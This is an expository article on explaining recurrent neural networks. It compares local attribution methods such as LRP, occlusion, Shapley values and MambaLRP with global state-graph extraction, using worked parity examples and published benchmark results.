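# Global and local explanations of recurrent neural networks

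## What a recurrent network computes and two ways to explain it

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as the words of a review or the events on a bank account, one item at a time. It carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next, so its output can depend on every item so far. Engineers have long used such networks for sentiment analysis, translation and fraud detection. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer family, linear recurrent networks, of which Mamba is the best known. The computation they require grows in proportion to the length of the text, while a transformer's grows with the square of the length.

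The hidden state also makes these networks hard to explain, because it often has hundreds of entries, and individual entries need not represent anything a person would recognise. Some researchers therefore explain one prediction at a time, usually by scoring each item in the input. Others try to describe how the network behaves over all the sequences it may receive.

### The update and the readout

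Write x_t for the item the network reads at step t, and h_t for the hidden state after that step. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, put the whole computation in two lines:

h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)

y_t = W h_t + b

The first line is the update, which applies the same function F at every step, starting from some initial state h_0. The second line is the readout, a final layer that turns a hidden state into one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A sentiment classifier normally uses only the readout of the last hidden state, after the whole review. Applying the readout to an earlier hidden state, such as the one after the third word of a twenty-word review, gives an intermediate prediction. The series of hidden states the network passes through on one sequence is its trajectory.

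In the simplest recurrent network, F multiplies the old hidden state and the new item by fixed matrices, adds the results and squashes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. Each step changes the whole vector, so it is hard to keep information for long. The two standard refinements, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), add gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step from the current item and the previous hidden state. It multiplies another vector entry by entry, leaving an entry almost unchanged where the gate is near 1 and almost erasing it where the gate is near 0.

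Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, write out both designs. The GRU's update is a blend of old and new,

h_t = z_t ⊙ h_{t-1} + (1 − z_t) ⊙ (new content),

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication and z_t is the update gate. An entry whose gate is close to 1 survives the step almost untouched. A second gate, the reset gate, controls how much of the old hidden state goes into the new content. The LSTM has a separate store, the cell state: a forget gate scales what the cell already holds, an input gate scales what comes in, and an output gate sets how much of the cell appears in h_t. For an LSTM, then, F acts on a pair of vectors, and an account of what the network has stored must include the cell.

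Most methods of explanation can ignore these differences and treat F as a single function. Two tables of its derivatives matter a good deal, though. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how far each output of a function moves when each of its inputs moves slightly. Since F takes two arguments, it has two Jacobians: the input Jacobian J^inp, taken with respect to the current item, and the recurrent Jacobian J^rec, taken with respect to the previous hidden state. For small changes (written Δ),

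Δh_t ≈ J^rec Δh_{t-1} + J^inp Δx_t.

*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) connects the input Jacobian to research on attribution, which scores input items by their contribution to a prediction, and the recurrent Jacobian to research on the network as a dynamical system.

The division of labour is less clean than that for any item but the last. By the chain rule, a small change to the item at step s alters the final hidden state h_T by

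J^rec_T · J^rec_{T-1} · … · J^rec_{s+1} · J^inp_s · Δx_s.

An early word affects the prediction only through a long sequence of recurrent steps. A derivative-based score for that word multiplies the Jacobians of all these steps and reduces the result to a single number.

### A network small enough to follow by hand

Suppose a network reads a stream of 0s and 1s and must report after each item whether it has read an odd number of 1s so far. Grazzi and colleagues give a solution whose hidden state is a single number h, starting at h_0 = 0. A 0 leaves h unchanged, and a 1 replaces h with 1 − h. The readout outputs h itself, so 1 means odd and 0 means even.

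One formula covers both cases: F(h, x) = h + x − 2hx. Put x = 0 and it gives h; put x = 1 and it gives 1 − h. Both Jacobians are now single numbers. The input Jacobian is 1 − 2h, with h the state before the step, and the recurrent Jacobian is 1 − 2x. On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 the network does this:

| Step | Item read | h before | h after | Input Jacobian | Recurrent Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
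| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |

The final report is 1, which is correct because the sequence contains three 1s, an odd number. The "h after" column also gives the intermediate predictions: odd, odd, even, odd. The input Jacobian has opposite signs at steps 1 and 3. The item is 1 at both steps, but it raises the hidden state at step 1 and lowers it at step 3 because the previous hidden state is different.

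Multiplying along the chain gives +1, −1, +1 and +1 as the derivatives of the final answer with respect to the four items. They are all the same size, which is correct because changing any one item would flip the answer, but they don't explain much about how the network works.

The network's rule fits in a state graph, a diagram whose nodes are states and whose arrows are the transitions between them:

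```
EVEN (h = 0)      ── 1 ──▶      ODD (h = 1)
0: stays here     ◀── 1 ──      0: stays here
```

A 1 leads to the other node, and a 0 leads back to the same one. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 therefore has the state trace even, odd, odd, even, odd. Computer scientists call such a diagram a finite automaton, and they noticed its resemblance to a recurrent network long ago. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) describes both as reading one symbol at a time and moving through a space of states, which is continuous in the network and discrete in the automaton.

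Each node here stands for exactly one hidden state, but a trained network can use many more states than the task needs. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a network with 100 hidden units on this same task, using every sequence up to length 10, and recorded which hidden states it reached and how it moved between them. The graph they extracted had far more than two nodes. Many were redundant, meaning that no future input would make their outputs differ, and merging them produced the two-node graph above. For larger tasks, researchers group many similar hidden states into one node from the start, which is called state abstraction.

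Grazzi and colleagues describe a second way to do the task, in which the network adds up the 1s and the readout checks whether the total is odd. On 1, 0, 1, 1 its hidden state is 1, 1, 2, 3. This is a poor design because the total grows without limit. A network with finite precision eventually can't represent it, and a readout that must tell odd from even at any size is hard to learn. Both networks compute the same function, so changing inputs and watching outputs gives the same results for both, but their trajectories on this input differ from the third step on. A state graph of the adding network is an endless chain of nodes, one per total. Merging the even totals into one node and the odd totals into another gives the two-node graph again. The merged graph gets every answer right, but it no longer shows whether the network keeps a running total or switches between two states.

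### Scope and object

A local explanation accounts for one prediction on one input sequence, while a global explanation describes how the network behaves over all the sequences it may receive. Local explanations dominate research on language. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) classed 46 of its 50 papers as local, though its focus on explanations that justify predictions tilts the count in that direction. According to *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability for language models, customers and physicians need local explanations because they are concerned with the decision in front of them, while scientists and business decision-makers generally favour global ones, and developers use both.

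The words "local" and "global" tend to bring a second distinction in with them unannounced. An explanation has a scope, which is one sequence or all of them. It also has an object, the thing it describes, which may be the input items or the hidden states. Scope and object can vary independently, and there is a method for every combination:

| | Object: input items | Object: hidden states |
|---|---|---|
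| **Scope: one sequence** | word heatmap | state trace |
| **Scope: all sequences** | heatmaps averaged over a dataset | state graph |

A word heatmap colours each word of one sentence by its attribution score. Averaging such scores over a dataset widens the scope and leaves the object alone. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, did this for a GRU that detects the takeover of bank accounts by fraudsters. They scored the events in every sequence the network had flagged and found that the most recent event accounted for 41% of the network's score on average. ("All sequences" is generous here, since the average covers only flagged ones.)

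*DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) is an interactive tool that explains a recurrent network through its hidden states, both globally and locally. Its global view is a state graph that summarises the network in a few dozen nodes, 40 for each of the two models in the user study. For a single sentence, it displays the state trace and colours each word by what the network would predict if the text stopped there. The colours can look like an attribution heatmap, but each one also depends on all the words before it.

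*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) sets global methods aside because they "represent average behavior" and so have limited value for explaining a specific prediction. This objection is fair for averaged heatmaps. In one fraudulent sequence that Bento and colleagues examine, the most recent event contributed 0.001 to a score of 0.84, while an event four steps earlier contributed 0.48; the 41% average would have badly misled an analyst. A state graph is also global, but it doesn't average over sequences. Each sequence has its own path through the graph, so an analyst can move from the global account to a single case without switching methods.

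Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues object that attribution leaves the recurrent core a black box, and they contrast it with their own global analysis of hidden states. Their objection concerns which part of the network is explained, not whether the explanation is local or global. A state trace for a single input is as local as a heatmap, yet it shows the hidden states inside the core. So when a state graph does better than a word heatmap, the reason could be its wider scope, its focus on hidden states, or both, and the comparison alone can't settle which.

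### Sequence-level behaviour

Much of the dispute is about what a network does over several steps, rather than how it responds to a single item. This sequence-level behaviour includes order effects, how long the network retains information, forgetting, loops, and getting stuck in a state.

The odd-or-even network is a poor guide to order effects, because shuffling its input never changes the final answer. In language, order can matter. For example, putting "not" directly before "bad" turns it into praise. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words in a sentiment network's test reviews, its accuracy fell by about 4%, close to the level of a simple model that ignores word order. The network could therefore get most of its correct answers without word order, but the rest depend on it.

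How long a network remembers something depends partly on the task. The same researchers trained a network on a small artificial language in which "not" reverses the next four items, and the trace that "not" left in the hidden state lasted four steps. In the network trained on real reviews, the disturbance from "not" or "extremely" died away over five to ten steps. The odd-or-even network must remember its one fact indefinitely. This memory is precarious because the recurrent Jacobian always has a size of exactly 1, so errors never shrink. If an error moves the hidden state from 0 to 0.1, the state stays 0.1 off permanently.

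Chung and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the update is affine in the hidden state (a matrix multiplication plus a constant, for any given input) and preserves its states exactly, it cannot correct errors in the directions that separate those states. They then trained a range of recurrent models on sequences of up to 60 items. Networks with a squashing function, or with gates that depend on the hidden state, still scored at least 90% on all three tasks at 1,000 items, the longest length tested. Most affine models failed earlier, but a few lasted to 1,000 items on the odd-or-even task, so the theorem can't be used to predict how soon a given network will fail.

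A recurrent network forgets when it loses information it still needs. Wang and colleagues show a toxic-comment classifier whose intermediate prediction turns negative at an insult, then positive at the later word "quarters". They read this as the network forgetting the insult. But they also found "quarters" in 27 positive training sentences and only one negative one, so the word may have outweighed an insult that the hidden state still carried. We can't tell which happened from the intermediate predictions alone.

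A loop is a trajectory that returns to where it has been, as the odd-or-even network's does on an unbroken run of 1s. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) also found loops in networks trained to imitate a process that jumps at random between a few unseen states. Their trajectories followed closed orbits and lingered in slow regions until something pushed them into the next. A network is stuck, the extreme case of lingering, when later items no longer move it out of a state. This is the correct behavior for a network that reports whether it has read any 1, since it should never leave its "yes" state, but a sentiment classifier would be at fault if it got stuck on negative at the second word of a long, mostly glowing review.

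There are three competing views on how to explain a recurrent network. Defenders of attribution hold that people want a particular prediction explained, and that scores on the input items do this most directly. Advocates of state graphs want to show the network's whole behaviour in a diagram small enough to read. Proponents of the dynamical-systems view look for the explanation in the geometry of the hidden states, especially in fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, 2019) applies this view to sentiment networks. The three groups disagree about whether attribution can show sequence-level behaviour at all, whether a state graph is faithful to its network, and whether having such a graph helps people understand the network's errors.

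## The case for explaining single predictions by attribution

Attribution can show a fraud analyst which events led a model to flag an account. The scores can also take little computation, since some methods need only one forward and one backward pass through the sequence. Defenders' boldest claim is that a good method captures order as well as content, so the same item scores differently depending on what came before it. Without this sensitivity to order, attribution would be better suited to word-count models than to recurrent networks.

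Here y(x) is the readout's score for one class after the network has read the sequence x = (x_1, …, x_T), and R_t is the attribution score of item t. When the items are words, each x_t is a vector of numbers, and R_t is the sum of the scores of its entries.

### Derivatives and altered inputs

Gradient times input multiplies each item by the derivative of the output with respect to it:

R_t = (∂y/∂x_t) · x_t

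Backpropagation through time carries gradients back along the chain of Jacobians described earlier, so one backward pass gives the scores of all T items. But a derivative describes only the effect of tiny changes around the actual input. Where the output has levelled off, small changes to a word hardly affect it, so the word scores near zero even if the prediction depends on it.

Integrated gradients gets round this by averaging the derivative along a straight line from a neutral baseline input x′ to the real one:

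R_t = (x_t − x′_t) · ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂x_t (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, a computer takes the derivative at several points along the line, running a full backward pass through time at each. The scores then add up to y(x) − y(x′), a property called completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that completeness can also test faithfulness, but that methods built to satisfy it pass trivially. Choosing a baseline is less straightforward. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) tried the method on an LSTM that classified Yelp reviews. They consulted the method's creators, chose a row of full stops as the baseline and rescaled the scores, but still had to discard about 6% of the reviews because of numerical problems.

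Occlusion dispenses with derivatives. It replaces one item with zero, runs the network again and records the change:

R_t = y(x) − y(x with x_t = 0)

This method assigns credit by working forward through the network rather than back from the output. Altering the item at step t changes the hidden state at that step and every later one, and the item's score is the resulting difference in the final output. This takes one extra run per item.

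LIME alters many items at once. *Learning to Explain* (2026) describes it as a sparse linear stand-in for the network around one input. Let z be a list of 0s and 1s saying which items to keep, and x_z the altered sequence. LIME looks for the linear model g(z) = w_0 + Σ w_t z_t that minimises

Σ_z π(z) · [y(x_z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original and Ω(g) penalises explanations with many terms. The score of item t is w_t. (Wang and colleagues used LIME as the rival to their state-graph tool in a user study.)

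The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, give the general formula, which for a sequence reads

R_t = Σ_S [ |S|! (T − |S| − 1)! / T! ] · [ y(S ∪ {t}) − y(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of items that leave out t, and y(S) is the network's output when the items not in S are replaced with stand-ins. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output when item t is restored, taken over all orders of restoring the items. Computing it exactly takes 2^T runs, so practical versions estimate it by sampling. Like occlusion, both LIME and Shapley values assign credit across time steps by rerunning the network on the altered sequence.

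The odd-or-even network shows how far these methods can differ on something small enough to check by hand. It read 1, 0, 1, 1 and reported 1, for odd. With 0 as the stand-in for a missing item, the scores are:

| Method | Item 1 (a 1) | Item 2 (a 0) | Item 3 (a 1) | Item 4 (a 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
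| Shapley value | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Occlusion tests whether the output would change if one item alone were removed, and it would for each 1. Shapley values and integrated gradients divide an output of 1 among the items, so each 1 gets a third. Without its penalty term, LIME can give each 1 any score between 0, when all altered copies have equal weight, and 1, when only the nearest copies count. The 0 scores 0 under every method because replacing it with another 0 changes nothing, even though replacing it with a 1 would have flipped the output. Readers can therefore learn little from a score unless they know the method and the replacement value used.

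### Following credit through the gates

Two further methods use the inside of the network. In an LSTM, the cell state c_t and the hidden state h_t follow

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

where f_t, i_t and o_t are the forget, input and output gates and g_t is the new content.

Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch and colleagues designed for LSTMs, runs forward in time. The analyst picks a word or phrase, and the method splits the hidden state and the cell state at every step into two parts. For the hidden state, h_t = β_t + γ_t, where β_t comes from the phrase alone and γ_t holds everything else, including interactions between the phrase and its surroundings. The phrase's score is Wβ_T, where W is the readout matrix.

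The difficulty is that a gate squashes a sum, and the squashed sum doesn't come apart into one piece per term. Murdoch and colleagues average over the orders in which the terms could have arrived. With two terms, the share of the first is

L(a) = ½ [tanh(a) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(a + b) − tanh(b)]

Once every gate is written as a sum, the products in the cell update expand into many terms. Terms that come only from the phrase go to β, and all other terms go to γ. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) generalises the method by letting the analyst choose which of these terms count towards the phrase.

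Contextual decomposition has the advantage of giving phrases their own scores. In "used to be my favorite", the other methods that Murdoch and colleagues tried gave "favorite" a neutral or strongly negative score, because that score also reflected the rest of the phrase. Contextual decomposition gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) runs backward. It starts with the output y(x) and hands it down as "relevance", dividing each neuron's amount among the neurons that fed it. For a neuron j with total input z_j = Σ_i z_i w_ij + b_j, the neuron i below it receives

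R_i = Σ_j [ z_i w_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) ] · R_j

The small number ε prevents division by zero. Total relevance stays constant from the output back to the input, except for what ε and the constant terms b_j absorb, so the item scores add up to roughly the output.

This formula covers sums, but a gate multiplies. For a product of a gate and a signal, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, defend a blunt rule:

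R_gate = 0,  R_signal = R_product

They reason that gates control the flow of information and are not information themselves. They also give a mathematical argument. LRP can take its shares from a Taylor expansion around a nearby point where the product is zero. A gate never quite reaches zero, so the signal has to, and the nearest such point leaves the gate where it was. The gate's term in the expansion therefore vanishes. (The signal's term is slightly off when the tanh function has flattened out.)

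With this rule it is easy to see what happens over time. If the new content depends only on the current item, a simplification that Arras and colleagues also make, unrolling the cell update from an empty cell gives

c_T = Σ_t (f_T · f_{T−1} · … · f_{t+1}) · i_t g_t

and each step receives relevance in proportion to its own term in that sum. A step's credit is the part of its content that the later forget gates let through. With forget gates at 0.9, about 12% is left after twenty steps. To stop this fading, the same chapter proposes LSTMs whose forget gates stay at 1.

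A drawback of the rule is that a word gets no credit for wiping the cell. If a word does this by closing the forget gate, the earlier words rightly get no credit, but the word itself can get credit only through the content it adds.

### Subtraction as a test of order

Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a film review, so it is hard to tell a bad explanation from a good explanation of a bad network. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by using arithmetic tasks. Each item in the input sequence has two slots. Two items at random positions have a number in the first slot, and every other item has a distractor in the second. One task is to add the two first-slot numbers, and the other is to subtract the later one from the earlier one.

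An LSTM with a single memory cell, and so 17 trainable parameters, can solve either task. Each network was trained on 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 items and tested on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14. The experiments used 50 networks per task, all of which had learned their task almost perfectly. About half the training runs reached that level on addition and a third on subtraction.

A network can add the numbers in a sequence by totaling the first slot of each item, so the order of the items doesn't matter. In subtraction, the order determines the sign of each number's score. For 0.9 followed by 0.6, the answer is 0.3 and the correct scores are +0.9 and −0.6. If the numbers are swapped, the answer is −0.3 and the correct scores are +0.6 and −0.9. The sign can't be determined from the item 0.9 alone, so the network has to store whether it has already read a number, and an attribution method has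 to reflect that stored information.

A correct method's scores should therefore correlate at +100% with both numbers on addition, and at +100% with one number and −100% with the other on subtraction. The distractors should receive scores of zero. These are the averages over the 50 networks, in per cent. "Share" is the percentage of the total absolute score given to the two relevant numbers.

| Method | Addition: first number | Addition: second | Addition: share | Subtraction: first number | Subtraction: second | Subtraction: share |
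|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 99.96 | 99.95 | 99.7 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| LRP, gates get nothing | 99.995 | 99.995 | 99.95 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Occlusion | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.8 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.997 | 99.997 | 99.9 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
| LRP, gate and signal share equally | 29.0 | 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP, shares in proportion | 0.8 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |
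| LRP, in proportion to absolute size | 7.0 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |

Four methods pass on addition, but only gradient times input and LRP with the no-relevance rule pass on subtraction. Occlusion placed three quarters of its scoring on distractors. Arras and colleagues suspect that it fails because every training sequence contained two relevant numbers and occlusion removes one. Judging from the set-up, it may also fail because a zeroed item has nothing in either slot and no such item occurred in training, so even removing a distractor gives the network an unfamiliar input. Arras and colleagues attribute the failure of contextual decomposition to gates that are almost fully open or shut, where the averaging trick becomes inaccurate.

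This is good evidence for the claim about order, since two methods applied to a trained network recovered which number came first. It is weaker support for using gradient times input, because both tasks are linear. For a network that computes a − b, the derivatives are +1 and −1, so multiplying by the input gives the right answer almost by definition. Arras and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient. The scores also show only that the network kept track of the order, not how it did so.

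### Words in film reviews

In the same paper, Arras and colleagues then tested a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each sentence in both directions, trained to sort film reviews into five classes from very negative to very positive. If a method finds the words that matter, deleting them should hurt the network's performance more than deleting random words. They deleted up to three words from each of the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words. They scaled the results so that random deletion scored 0 and a version of occlusion based on changes in probability scored 100.

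| Method | Deleting the words most in favour of the true class | Deleting the words most against it |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, gates get nothing | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion on the raw output | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP, shares in proportion | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, gate and signal share equally | −3 | 3 |

The left column covers sentences the network classified correctly, where removing the words a good method picks should lower accuracy, and the right column covers sentences it misclassified, where removing them should raise accuracy. Gradient times input falls well behind once the task is no longer linear. The test favours occlusion, which also works by removing words and watching the output. LRP nearly matches occlusion in the left column with a single backward pass, which is the best argument for its efficiency.

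Murdoch and colleagues had used a different check on their LSTMs, comparing word scores with the coefficients of a simple logistic regression. On film reviews, the correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition, 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for the other methods. Arras and colleagues object that such a regression ignores word order and context, so the word scores for an LSTM that uses them ought to differ from the regression's coefficients. The objection seems right and is a reason to trust the arithmetic test more.

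Over 213 two-word phrases like "not good" that the network classed as negative, LRP gave the negation an average score of +2.5 towards the negative class and the positive word −1.4. In "very good", it gave "very" +1.1 and "good" +4.5 towards the very positive class. LRP thus scored "not" as opposing the word after it and "very" as reinforcing it.

These averages cover only the phrases where negation worked. Of all the pairs they built, the network classed 60% as negative, 26% as neutral and 14% as positive, and they kept only the negation words that succeeded in at least 40% of cases. These were "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor". The heatmap uses "not" to represent them, although "not" isn't one of the five. When a negative word was negated, the network still classed 99% of the phrases as negative or very negative, so there was no successful pattern to average.

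Scores can also be useful when the network is wrong. The network misclassified "it never fails to engage us", and the heatmap showed that "never" contributed nothing to the prediction, although it did contribute in "never engages us". Arras and colleagues think the strongly negative sentiment of "fails" masked its effect. A developer could test this on more sentences with "never fails".

### Scoring events instead of the hidden state

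In the film-review network a word is a single item with a single score. Bank data is harder, because each event has dozens of features and an account may have hundreds of events. KernelSHAP, a widely used tool, estimates Shapley values with a linear fit like LIME's, but with the weights

π(z) = (m − 1) / [ C(m, |z|) · |z| · (m − |z|) ]

where m is the number of things to score, |z| the number kept, and C(m, |z|) the number of ways to choose them. It expects a model with one input. A recurrent network at its last step has two, the current event and the hidden state left by all the earlier ones.

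Bento and colleagues consider three ways to handle this. In one, an analyst freezes the hidden state and alters only the current event, but then past events get no score. In another, the analyst treats the hidden state as an extra feature and switches it on and off as a block. All past events then share a single score, because the hidden state has already mixed them together and switching it off removes them all at once. The analyst can't tell from that score whether the trouble was last week's password change or this morning's login.

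TimeSHAP, their own method, alters the sequence before the network reads it. Let X be a table with one column per event and B a table of average values from the training data. For a list z of events to keep, column t of the altered table is

z_t X_t + (1 − z_t) B_t

The network then recomputes every hidden state from the beginning, so an event's score includes any effect it had through the memory. The same procedure can be applied to rows of the table to score features, or to a single entry to score one feature of one event.

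The number of combinations doubles with every event. The median account had about 139 events, so the 32,000 combinations that Bento and colleagues sampled were a tiny fraction of the total. They therefore lump the oldest events together. Working back from the present, the algorithm splits the sequence into an older and a newer part and computes exact Shapley values for the two. It stops once the older part's score is below 0.025 in absolute value. This reduced the median to 14 events and allowed exact scores for 58% of the sequences, up from 10%. The lumped events again share one score, and although the algorithm checks that this score is small, a small total could still be the sum of two large contributions of opposite sign. The scores also remained unsteady, with a standard deviation over ten runs of 98% of their mean, compared with 171% without lumping.

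The latest event contributed almost nothing in the fraudulent sequence mentioned earlier, which had 286 events, of which the algorithm grouped the oldest 277 together. A change to the account settings scored highest. It was followed by a login and a transaction, a series that fraud analysts recognise as a typical account takeover. The network had already raised its estimate by the time of the latest transaction. Across all the flagged accounts, the client's age was among the features that contributed most, which made Bento and colleagues suspicious. A later audit found a higher rate of false alarms for older clients.

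*NeuroView-RNN* (Barberan et al., 2022) builds scoring by time step into the network itself. It joins the hidden states from all time steps into one long vector and feeds it to a single linear classifier, whose weights show how much each step counts towards the decision. This method requires training a new network, and each step's score belongs to a hidden state that already contains traces of earlier items.

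### Attribution for Mamba and its relatives

Most of these methods date from the years when LSTMs and GRUs dominated. In Mamba the central update is

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

and the network computes A_t, B_t and C_t afresh from each item. Once they have their values the update is linear, so the contribution of item j to the output at step i is simply C_i · A_i · … · A_{j+1} · B_j x_j. The A matrices do the job of the LSTM's forget gates. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) uses these coefficients as attention weights, numbers that say how much each position draws on each earlier one, and builds what its authors believed were the first explanations for Mamba. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extended the approach to more of the network's parts and to other recurrent designs such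 as RWKV.

In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) start instead from gradient times input and check whether each component conserves relevance. Mamba's activation function, the update above, and a gate that multiplies the result do not. For the update, they treat A_t, B_t and C_t as constants during the backward pass, so that, as in the LSTM rule, whatever controls the flow gets no relevance. At the multiplying gate, however, they split relevance equally between the two branches and report that this works better than giving it all to one, although equal splitting was one of the rules that did worse in the LSTM tests. Unlike an LSTM's gate, Mamba's is not confined to values between 0 and 1, so it may well carry content of its own.

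The main test compares deleting the least relevant parts of the input first with deleting the most relevant first. The larger the gap in the network's output, the better the explanation. On film reviews, with a Mamba model of 1.4 billion parameters, MambaLRP scored 1.248, a simpler form of LRP 0.961, the better of two attention-based methods 0.626 and integrated gradients 0.216. Gradient times input scored −0.106, the same as random. Most of the gain comes from holding A_t, B_t and C_t constant. In a separate test, leaving out that step cut the score from 1.978 to 0.577 on film reviews and from 4.715 to 0.144 on images.

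Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also hid a passkey in long stretches of filler text and asked a 2.8-billion-parameter model to retrieve it. The tokens (words or pieces of words) that MambaLRP marked as most relevant were at the passkey's location. This check is useful because a model can produce a correct answer for the wrong reason, which accuracy alone would not reveal.

Later work has made LRP easier to apply. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) defines rules for 47 basic operations instead of for whole network designs, and these rules cover 3,397 of the 3,421 operations in a small Mamba model. Its faithfulness tests used other architectures, so we know that the method runs on Mamba but not whether its scores there are right. In October 2026, Stefani and colleagues compared MambaLRP's heatmaps for an image version of Mamba with records of where people looked. The two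 matched well on medical images. On natural images they covered much the same regions, but their intensities hardly correlated. This mismatch doesn't count against the heatmaps, because it may come from the network, which wasn't trained to match human gaze.

MambaLRP had more mixed results in *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025), which introduces a method that splits each Mamba layer's output into one contribution per token. Pitorro and Treviso trained small models to copy a string of 50 tokens, where each copied token should depend on its original. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, LaTIM scored 0.88, an attention-based method 0.84 and MambaLRP 0.40. On German-to-English translation, MambaLRP matched human word alignments better than the version of LaTIM that also combines all layers, with error rates of 0.50 on the smaller model and 0.47 on the larger, compared with 0.68 and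 0.69. LaTIM did slightly better than MambaLRP, at 0.46 and 0.44, when Pitorro and Treviso used only its best layer. These tests measure how well an attribution matches the alignment a person would expect, whereas the deletion test measures effect on the output, so a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

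## The case for drawing the network as a state graph

An attribution score for an early word condenses everything the network did afterwards into one number. Advocates of state graphs want to show what happened in between. They start from the fact that the network computes each hidden state from the previous one and the current input, h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t). If two different openings leave a GRU in the same hidden state, it will make the same predictions from then on, given the same subsequent words. The hidden state therefore holds everything about the past that can still affect the output. Engineers have long described such systems, from lifts to network protocols, by listing their states and the events that move them from one state to another.

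Wang and colleagues built DeepSeer on this idea. They compare a recurrent network with ordinary software, which a programmer can pause to read its variables. The network's nearest equivalent to those variables is its hidden state, but in the networks they gave to users this was a vector of 256 numbers. DeepSeer groups similar vectors into a few dozen abstract states that a programmer can read. The graph of these states also shows sequence-level behaviour. An order effect appears when the same word leads to different nodes depending on the previous node. A ring of arrows is a loop, and a node with no way out is a state in which the network gets stuck.

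### Casey's theorem

Drawing a recurrent network as a state graph is an older idea than most attribution methods. Around 1990, researchers trained very small recurrent networks to recognise formal languages, sets of strings that follow an exact rule. A common benchmark was the seven Tomita grammars, one of which allows any string of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row. A small automaton recognises each of these languages, so the researchers knew what a correct state graph would look like. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* recounts that Giles and colleagues proposed in 1991 and 1992 to cluster a trained network's hidden states and use the clusters as the states of an automaton. This worked very well on artificial languages like these.

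Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, gave a theoretical reason to expect this. If a network robustly performs the computation of a finite automaton, it must organise its hidden states to mimic the smallest automaton that can do the job. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* spells out what that means. Each state i of the automaton has its own region X_i in the space of hidden states. The regions don't overlap, and each has some volume, so it is more than a point or a thin line. The starting state h_0 lies in the region of the automaton's initial state, and the readout gives the right output everywhere in a region. The main condition concerns the update. Whenever item x takes the automaton from state j to state i,

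F(h, x) ∈ X_i for every h in X_j.

The odd-or-even network meets these conditions if its regions run from −0.2 to 0.2 for EVEN and from 0.8 to 1.2 for ODD, and its readout rounds to the nearer answer. Reading a 1 moves each region exactly onto the other, and reading a 0 leaves both in place. A single error of 0.1 is therefore harmless. But if every step adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the hidden state leaves its region after about twenty 0s in a row, because nothing pulls it back. To withstand small errors at every step, a network needs an update that pulls hidden states inwards. The same pull bunches the states into the kind of groups a clustering method is designed to find.

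The theorem is a strong argument for state graphs on formal languages but a weaker one for film reviews, where no known automaton does the task. It guarantees that the regions exist, but a given clustering method may not find them. One region may hold several separate clusters, as it must in the network with 100 hidden units that kept many redundant states on the odd-or-even task. *Fool's Gold* warned early on that extraction can return illusory machines, and this objection about faithfulness is still unresolved.

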